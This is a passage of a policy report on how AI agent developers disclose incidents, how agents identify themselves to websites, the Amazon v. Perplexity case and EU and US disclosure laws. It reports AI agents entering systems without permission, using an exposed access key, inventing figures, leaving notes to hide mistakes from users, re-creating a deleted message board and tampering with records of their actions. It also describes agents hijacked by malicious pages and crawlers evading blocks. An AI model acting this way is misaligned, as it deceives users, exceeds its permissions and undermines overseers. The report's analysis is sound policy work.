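| AISI tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 5 August |

The delay over Gemini may have affected AISI. AISI's agents began acting outside their test on 25 July, about two months after Gemini reached the internet during a hacking exercise. If Irregular or Google had noticed in May and warned other testers, AISI would have had a strong reason to restrict its agents' access. AISI published its own incident within about a week of discovering it, after informing GitHub, which hosted the targeted software project.

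OpenAI took longer to tell Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reconstructs the dates from several news reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing old activity because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned. OpenAI didn't know what its model had done for roughly the first 58 of those days, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have shortened only the last 26 or so.

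The Australian government lost time too. Staff read the email on 11 September, informed the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages also showed delays and worries in Canberra. Sending the warning to a named security contact would probably have saved several days.

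OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A company can give an early warning and still investigate carefully. METR, which wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, METR suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts more quickly.

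*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. Companies could therefore largely decide when to report them.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment in its models. Gibson (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal. OpenAI now aims to publish cases from which outsiders can learn what causes misalignment and how well its safeguards work. It will give priority to a case if it reveals a new way for models to go wrong, shows that a familiar problem has changed substantially, or casts doubt on something people had believed about safety. Over time, it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers,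 outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, a model was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county when it found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented them. In another, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model left themselves notes with instructions to hide mistakes from the user. These cases are more useful to a customer than a general promise of safety. A business that reads about the access key, for example, could restrict which sites and services its agent can reach and check the agent's figures against the original source.

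The framework is less useful to someone whose system an agent has entered. Its priorities help OpenAI decide which cases are worth publishing, but they don't commit the company to a deadline or to warning the affected party first. The Medicare breach was not among the six cases, although OpenAI had known about it for about a month. OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave it out, since it had emailed Services Australia only six days earlier and publicity could have drawn attackers to a weakness the agency had not yet fixed.

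The focus on misalignment is also a limitation. If OpenAI used the word as Google did, it could leave out a break-in that it blamed on a contractor's mistake or a confusing task. A rule based on what happened, such as "an agent entered a system without permission", would leave the company less room for interpretation.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure helps people who can act on it. Perplexity's customers could have changed how they used Comet if they had known the results of its audit. Other testers can learn from AISI's report, which recommends tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Regulators can follow up on a report with questions. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

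But a company can know about a problem and still fail to stop it. At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers described what happened after the company found its agents' message board. Scientific American reported that OpenAI deleted the board, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system, but the agents re-created the board by another method. Publishing the discovery would not have stopped them from doing so. Hobbhahn said of such behaviour that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it."

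Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the incidents involved different technical failures but shared a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring would also improve disclosure, because OpenAI could have told Australia about the Medicare breach in June if it had noticed the breach then. In the AISI tests, other people's caution limited the damage. The software maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was dangerous opened it only in an isolated environment.

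## Do agents tell people and websites that they are machines?

Most of the surveyed agents have no published rule about telling people that they are AI, and few give websites a reliable way to recognise them. These are different kinds of disclosure, so a shop's chat agent could tell every customer that it is an AI and still look like an ordinary person using Chrome when it visits a supplier's website.

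### Telling people

Someone who opens ChatGPT Agent knows that it is software. Disclosure matters more to people who did not choose to deal with an agent, such as a receptionist who answers an email from one or a shopper who chats with "Anna" from customer service. A shopper who knew that Anna was an AI agent might check the refund policy before relying on Anna's answer, or ask to speak to a person. Some laws require businesses to give this kind of notice.

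Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default for disclosing that they are AI. Their heading for this finding, "Most agents do not disclose their AI nature", is stronger than the count supports, because some of the 21 may disclose it without documenting that they do.

Enterprise platforms generally leave it to the business that deploys an agent to disclose that it is a machine. They have some reason to, because some agents only tidy internal records and never talk to anyone. But a platform could turn on a notice by default for every agent that talks to outsiders and let businesses turn it off. Without that default, a shopper learns that a shop's agent is a machine only if the shop tells her.

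Only three of the 30 agents support watermarking, which marks images, sound or video as AI-generated. Examples include SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin. Many of the agents mainly handle text, forms and records, so watermarking would do little for the people they deal with. For example, a watermark on a product photo wouldn't show the shopper that Anna is a machine.

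### What a website sees

Suppose an agent visits a hotel's website to look for a room.

1. The agent's browser connects from an IP address, the number that tells the hotel's server where to send its reply. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the address belongs to the developer or a cloud company. If it runs on the user's laptop, the address is the user's own.
2. The agent may read robots.txt, a public file in which the site asks automated visitors to stay away from some or all of its pages. Site owners wrote these files mainly for crawlers, programs that collect large numbers of pages for uses such as search engines. The file blocks nothing, so it works only if the visitor chooses to comply.
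3. The browser requests a page. The request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or other software. The sender writes this line and can put anything in it.
4. The hotel's server sends the page, refuses, or shows a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. It may also consider how quickly the visitor clicks and whether the visitor has logged in.

The survey recorded what developers had published about this behaviour.

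| Web conduct at the end of 2025 | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges | 7 |
| Use strings like Chrome's, with home or local IP addresses | 6 |
| State that their crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
| Sign their requests | 1 |
| Give no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how they reach the web | 16 |

The seven agents in the first row are the easiest to check because a site can compare both the name and the address with the published lists. An impostor could easily copy the name but would have much more trouble sending requests from the developer's addresses. At least 17 agents fall into neither of the first two rows.

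An agent can have a Chrome-like user-agent string without its developer intending to disguise it. A browser agent running on the user's own laptop has the user's IP address, and its developer may have kept the user-agent string of the browser software it was built on. This defense is weaker for Browser Use, because its developer advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

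Staufer and colleagues found that the 16 agents without a clear statement were often enterprise platforms, which reach the web through another company's scraper or search service. The hotel then sees that company's software, so even a developer that wants its agent to be recognisable may have little control over how the agent appears.

The six developers' promise to respect robots.txt covers only their crawlers. Agents that carry out a user's task often ignore the file, so a company can keep its promise while its agent opens pages that the site has asked bots to avoid.

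In August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Restrictions by name can affect only bots that identify themselves, so developers that identify their agents honestly are the easiest to restrict. This gives other developers a reason not to identify theirs.

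### How an agent signs a request

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. ChatGPT Agent uses HTTP Message Signatures, a method defined in the internet standard RFC 9421. HTTP is the set of rules by which browsers and websites exchange messages. The developer keeps secret a private key, the only key that can produce the signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it.

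In the hotel example, the agent's request might contain these parts.

| Part of the request | Example | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Fetch a page | Yes |
| Website | The hotel's domain name | Yes |
| Page | The list of rooms for 9 May | Yes |
| Time created and time of expiry | 14:00:00 and 14:01:00 | Yes |
| Name of the key | "agent-key-7" | Yes |
| User-agent string | "TripAgent/2.0" | No |

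The check takes four steps.

1. The agent's software arranges the covered parts into a short text in a fixed format and uses the private key to compute a signature from it.
2. It sends the request with two extra lines. One lists the covered parts, the times and the name of the key, and the other contains the signature.
3. The hotel's server finds the public key with that name in the developer's published list. It then rebuilds the short text from the request it has received.
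4. The server checks the signature against the text and the public key. If someone has changed the page or the website on the way, or signed with a different key, the check fails. The server can also reject the request if it arrives after 14:01:00.

The sender decides which parts of the request the signature covers. In this example it doesn't cover the user-agent string, so someone could alter that string without making the check fail. For a booking, the signature should also cover a digest, a short code computed from the contents of the form, because otherwise someone could change the dates or the number of guests without the hotel noticing.

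A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed those parts of the request. The hotel could then let the agent past its bot filter, and would know which company to contact if something went wrong. Someone who copied the whole request could still send it again before it expired, unless the hotel's server recorded earlier requests and rejected repeats.

The signature doesn't show who the user is, whether the user approved the booking, or whether the agent is safe. If a malicious page hijacked the agent, as researchers showed could happen with Comet, the agent's requests would still have valid signatures. A missing signature doesn't show whether a request came from a person or an agent, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests either.

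At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the survey that signed its requests, though others may have started since. Signing is relatively easy for OpenAI because the agent browses from OpenAI's servers, where the private key can stay. If an agent runs in a browser on the user's laptop, the developer would have to either put a key on the laptop, where someone could copy it, or sign each request on its own servers.

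### Assistant or crawler?

Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for a user, so robots.txt should not apply to them. That is reasonable for a single page. If a manager asks a human assistant to look up a hotel's cancellation policy, nobody expects the assistant to read robots.txt first. The argument is weaker when an agent opens hundreds of pages to answer one question, because the load on the hotel's server is then much closer to that of a crawler.

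The comparison also doesn't justify hiding that an agent is a machine. A human assistant who calls the hotel can usually say whom they work for, and the hotel can decline to deal with them.

Perplexity publishes user-agent strings for two of its bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. But Cloudflare, which sells website security and bot-control tools, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to evade blocks. A publisher that had blocked both published names could therefore have wrongly believed it had kept Perplexity out. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the problem, and its finding concerns crawlers, not Comet. The finding is still a good reason to treat a published name as useful only if the company always uses it.

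### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Amazon wants shopping agents to identify themselves and to stay away from shops that refuse them. Its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Perplexity did neither. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Perplexity's Comet out of customers' private accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and says he did not deny that Comet was using the store without identifying itself.

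On 31 October, Amazon accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in a federal court in California a few days later. Perplexity replied in a blog post that Comet stores login details only on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor" (Customer Experience Dive).

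Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported in March that Perplexity had to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while Amazon's case against it continued. The judge, Maxine Chesney, had considered it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused her order about a week later and set it aside on 4 August.

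An earlier Ninth Circuit decision had seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held that a website could revoke another company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

The appeals judges distinguished Comet by which computer contacts Amazon. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's computer, where its assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the user's browser carries out on Amazon's site, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

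The judges concluded that the user "accesses" Amazon, with Comet's help. They therefore thought Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, or under California's equivalent. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The decision did not settle whether an agent has to identify itself. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in those laws and to Comet's use of Amazon, and left other claims open. They added in a footnote, reproduced in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

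The ruling could also discourage the most transparent design. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, recommends that developers avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. ChatGPT Agent connects to sites from OpenAI's servers and signs those connections. Comet avoids direct connections from its developer's computers, and Amazon says Comet does not identify itself. A developer that followed the advice would move its agent's browsing to users' computers, where signing is harder. No court has decided how the rule would apply to ChatGPT Agent, so the legal advantage of Comet's design is uncertain.

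On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter because the ruling depended on how Comet works. As of late September, Amazon had not proved the accusation and the case had no final judgment.

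Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new AI agent, on 20 September. It said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use login details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway, so a large shop has other ways to detect an agent, though a small hotel may not have them.

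### What shops, publishers and users have at stake

An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Shops have good reason to want to know when an agent places an order, because they have to deal with any returns, fraud and complaints that follow. But a delivery app advertises restaurants and takes orders under its own name, whereas Comet works inside the customer's existing account. Comet is partly like a delivery app and partly like a personal assistant, so neither comparison is enough to decide whether Amazon is right.

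Advertising gives Amazon another reason to object. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon made $68 billion from advertising the previous year, about 10% of its total revenue. An agent told to find the cheapest suitable kettle could skip the sponsored ones. Amazon also argues that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Some customers would miss those recommendations, but others might use an agent to avoid them.

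Amazon competes with the agents it blocks. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) mentions Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, and its "Buy For Me" feature, which lets people shop across brands within Amazon's app. PPC Land adds that the feature makes purchases from other companies' websites. This competition is a reason to ask for evidence of Amazon's security concerns, though it doesn't make them false.

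Publishers could lose advertising income too. If an agent reads a news article and summarizes it for its user, the user may never see the page. If the agent also looks like Chrome to the website, an advertiser might pay for an ad that no person saw. If the agent identified itself, the publisher could leave the visit out of its figures, charge for it or refuse it.

The ruling that lost Amazon its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent covered only two computer-access laws and one product. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in warning that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The ruling also left contract claims open, and Amazon's block on Muse shows that sites can still use technical barriers.

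One argument for letting users send agents to websites unannounced is that users could do the same tasks by hand. A person may compare 20 kettles on a shop's website and buy one without explaining why, and someone who can't easily use a mouse may need an agent to do the same. If every agent had to announce itself, a dominant shop could exclude agents that compete with its own, or show them worse offers. The Ninth Circuit made a related point when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

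Journalists and researchers also use automated tools. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief that the institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union. They warned that Amazon's interpretation of the law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. For example, a reporter checking whether a shop charges some customers more might need automated visits that the shop can't recognise, because otherwise it could show the reporter its best prices.

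But anonymity also helps people with worse aims. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, recalled a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As he understands it, RMG's software helped brokers grab scarce concert tickets. A fan trying to buy one ticket would probably want the website to recognise 500 agents in the same queue. Goldman thought site operators need legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but that they will claim more of it than they should.

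An agent has more reason to identify itself when it buys something, logs in to an account or writes to a stranger than when it reads a public page once. Reading a page once involves little that a person couldn't do, while the other actions leave someone else to deal with the result. That person or business could use a signature to find out which company's agent it was without learning the user's name.

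Developers will have little reason to adopt such a system if shops refuse every agent that identifies itself. Amazon may accept some agents on its own terms. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners.

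## What do the laws require agent developers to disclose?

By December 2026, laws in the European Union and California required the makers of the most powerful AI models to publish or report a good deal of safety information. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were about to take effect. All of these laws require much less of companies that build agents on another company's model, and none clearly requires developers to publish safety test results for the agent itself, rather than just its model.

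Staufer and colleagues inferred from their survey that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". The survey supports the first claim better than the second, since it shows that most developers published little when they had the choice, but not that a law would produce better information. The survey's cut-off was 31 December 2025, the day before California's law took effect. The EU's duties for models already applied, but the EU couldn't yet enforce them. The Index therefore describes a period when disclosure was still largely voluntary, and later surveys could use it as a baseline.

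### Who is bound, and by when

In this table, "operations" are the individual calculations a company runs to train a model. Their total number is a rough measure of the model's size and cost.

| Rule | Applies from | Who is bound | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Companies that put such models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
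| EU AI Act: telling people they face an AI | 2 August 2026 | Providers of systems that deal directly with people | None | The same |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers of systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring | 15 days, or less in the gravest cases | The same |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
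| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with several duties from 2028 | Much the same developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Six companies that volunteered | None in law | None |

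### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent counts as an "AI system". If a company builds an agent on someone else's model, the model's maker and the agent's maker have different duties.

The maker of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it. Only the summary is public, so a hotel choosing a booking agent would not see the rest.

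A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add other models to this group. Makers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks. Companies with models already on the market in August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

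Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. The code makes "without undue delay" more specific, for example by giving signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

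The rule that people must be told when they are dealing with an AI applies to many more agent developers. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design any system that interacts directly with people so that they are told it is an AI, unless that is obvious. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission says it wants to reduce deception and help people make informed choices. A shopper in the EU who chats with "Anna" should therefore get a notice, whatever the platform's default was in 2025. But the rule doesn't require Comet to identify itself to Amazon's shop, because it protects people, not websites.

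The strictest rules cover high-risk uses. Under the AI Act, an agent that answers customers' questions and processes refunds normally needs only the notice. An agent used to rank job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan is high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and give instructions to the business that deploys it. Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start. The duty to assess these effects applies from 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk rules in August 2026.

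These rules don't fit agents well. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. When they wrote in April 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. In November, a forum that advises the Commission on the Act was still discussing whether to include agents among its topics.

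### Three American state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. A state Assembly committee called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency" (California State Assembly).

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services and send the office summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

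New York and Illinois have adopted laws much like California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, for example, a developer can put the required information in a system card, so OpenAI would not need to write a second document. The developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

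According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which in practice means every major frontier developer. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce that state's law (Carahsoft), so a customer harmed by an agent would have to sue under some other law.

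Much of what developers disclose under these laws never reaches the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records act, and Illinois has a similar exemption. From 2029, an Illinois agency will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so a business could not use the report to find out which of two agents had caused more incidents.

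### The White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the White House has obtained voluntary promises. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence and committed to four layers of controls and audits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

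These steps may make the companies safer, but they mostly concern how a company checks itself. As reported, none requires a company to publish test results for an agent. Neither Perplexity nor HubSpot signed.

### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

The next table applies the rules to the three agents that Staufer and colleagues chose as case studies.

| Rule | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity's Comet | HubSpot's Breeze |
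|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models | Bind OpenAI, which makes the model | Bind mainly the makers of the models Comet uses | Bind OpenAI, whose models Breeze uses |
| EU notice that people face an AI | Binds OpenAI when the agent deals with people who might not realise | Binds Perplexity in the same situation | Binds HubSpot, and possibly the business that builds and names the agent |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, from December 2027 | Apply only to uses such as hiring | Apply only to uses such as hiring | Apply if a customer's agent ranks job applicants, for example |
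| California, New York and Illinois laws | Bind OpenAI for its frontier models | Probably do not bind Perplexity | Do not bind HubSpot |
| White House accord | OpenAI signed | Perplexity did not sign | HubSpot did not sign |

The entries for Comet are the least certain. Staufer and colleagues say that only frontier AI companies and Chinese developers run their own proprietary models, so Perplexity's Comet presumably runs on other companies' models. If Perplexity trained a large enough model itself, the state laws would apply to the company.

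HubSpot's annual revenue is well above $500 million, but that threshold matters only for companies that train frontier models. HubSpot could therefore sell agents to thousands of businesses and still have no duties under any of the three state laws. Under the EU Act, its duties depend largely on how its customers use its agents. If a shop uses Breeze to answer questions, the notice may be enough, but if the shop starts using it to rank job applicants, the full high-risk rules could apply from December 2027.

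Even OpenAI's duties are mostly about its models. The Illinois text requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Giving an existing model a browser and a terminal doesn't clearly count as modifying it. The required summaries also cover only catastrophic risks, so the state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to publish ChatGPT Agent's prompt-injection scores.

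The laws help agent builders indirectly, because a duty to test a widely used model can benefit every product built on it. The EU Act also gives agent builders a right to information about the model they use. Nannini and colleagues list other EU laws that can apply to agents, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and liability for defective products. HubSpot and Perplexity therefore have many legal duties in Europe, but few of them would require the companies to publish the safety information missing from the Index.

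### What counts as a reportable incident

The state laws define incidents so narrowly that most known failures of agents fall outside them. The Illinois text recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
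- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals hijacked a popular browser agent and took $5,000 from each of 10,000 users, the loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the threshold. If nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer, the developer would not have to report the theft.

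The attack on Hugging Face comes closest to the fourth kind. Many of OpenAI's agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and they were being tested on hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that this behavior did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold.

The deadlines also start later than they might seem to. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. They would not have started until OpenAI discovered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal in mid-August. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to officials in Illinois, not to the Australian government.

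The EU defines a "serious incident" somewhat more broadly, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that the definition also includes cybersecurity breaches.

Experts disagree about whether the Hugging Face attack was serious enough to be reportable. Fischer and Presta say that the definition arguably wouldn't cover it, and they link to an article by two legal scholars, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) says in its summary that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both pairs agree that a company could reasonably be unsure whether it has to report the next incident.

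OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. But a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

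### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack happened three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. By 31 July 2026, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models. Makers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

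In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. That judgment means the regulator wanted more information than OpenAI had volunteered, but it is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

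Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, did not name the companies, but she said publicly that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

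A company can be fined for refusing to answer such a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web. But the AI Office has limited staff for this work. Just over 40 of its more than 140 employees work in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

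The inquiry may also test whether the Act covers the attack at all. The legal commentator Zhang Ying explains the problem in a Chinese-language Huxiu article, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. Together, these definitions could exempt an unreleased model that breaks out of a laboratory, however dangerous it is.

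Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for any model already on sale at the time. The Commission could also argue that a company's duty to manage the risks of its released models includes testing them safely. By early December, the Commission had not announced a decision on either point.

The American state laws have narrow definitions but handle this situation better. Illinois will require large developers to send the state, every three months or on another schedule they set, a summary of the risks from using frontier models internally. They must also say in incident reports whether internal use was involved. Developers may therefore have to report on a model before it is on sale.

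### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that companies otherwise choose what the public learns. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, wanted the state to lead by "setting clear expectations for transparency, accountability and public safety" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). An expert group convened by Governor Newsom also strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the group's report encouraged lawmakers to take up the subject again.

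The missing disclosures recorded in the Index give supporters of compulsory disclosure some of their best evidence. Compulsory disclosure would also remove a disadvantage that companies now face if they publish safety results voluntarily. If Perplexity alone published how often attacks on its Comet browser succeeded, customers might think Comet was less safe than a competing product with no published results.

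Critics worry about the cost of compliance, especially for small companies. SB 1047 drew complaints of "heavy-handed mandates", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The worry is plausible in Europe, where Nannini and colleagues describe twelve steps for an agent provider to comply with the AI Act and eight related sets of EU rules. A start-up with five employees might need a lawyer to work through those steps before it has any customers.

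State lawmakers dealt with this objection by exempting nearly everyone. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that lawmakers may then have to act again. But the exemption also applies to large companies that only build agents. A threshold based on revenue or number of users, without the training test, would exempt the start-up and still cover HubSpot.

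Another objection is that companies might produce documents without becoming safer. Some supporters of strict rules share this concern. In an open letter to EU leaders, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to be ready to fine companies or remove models from the market.

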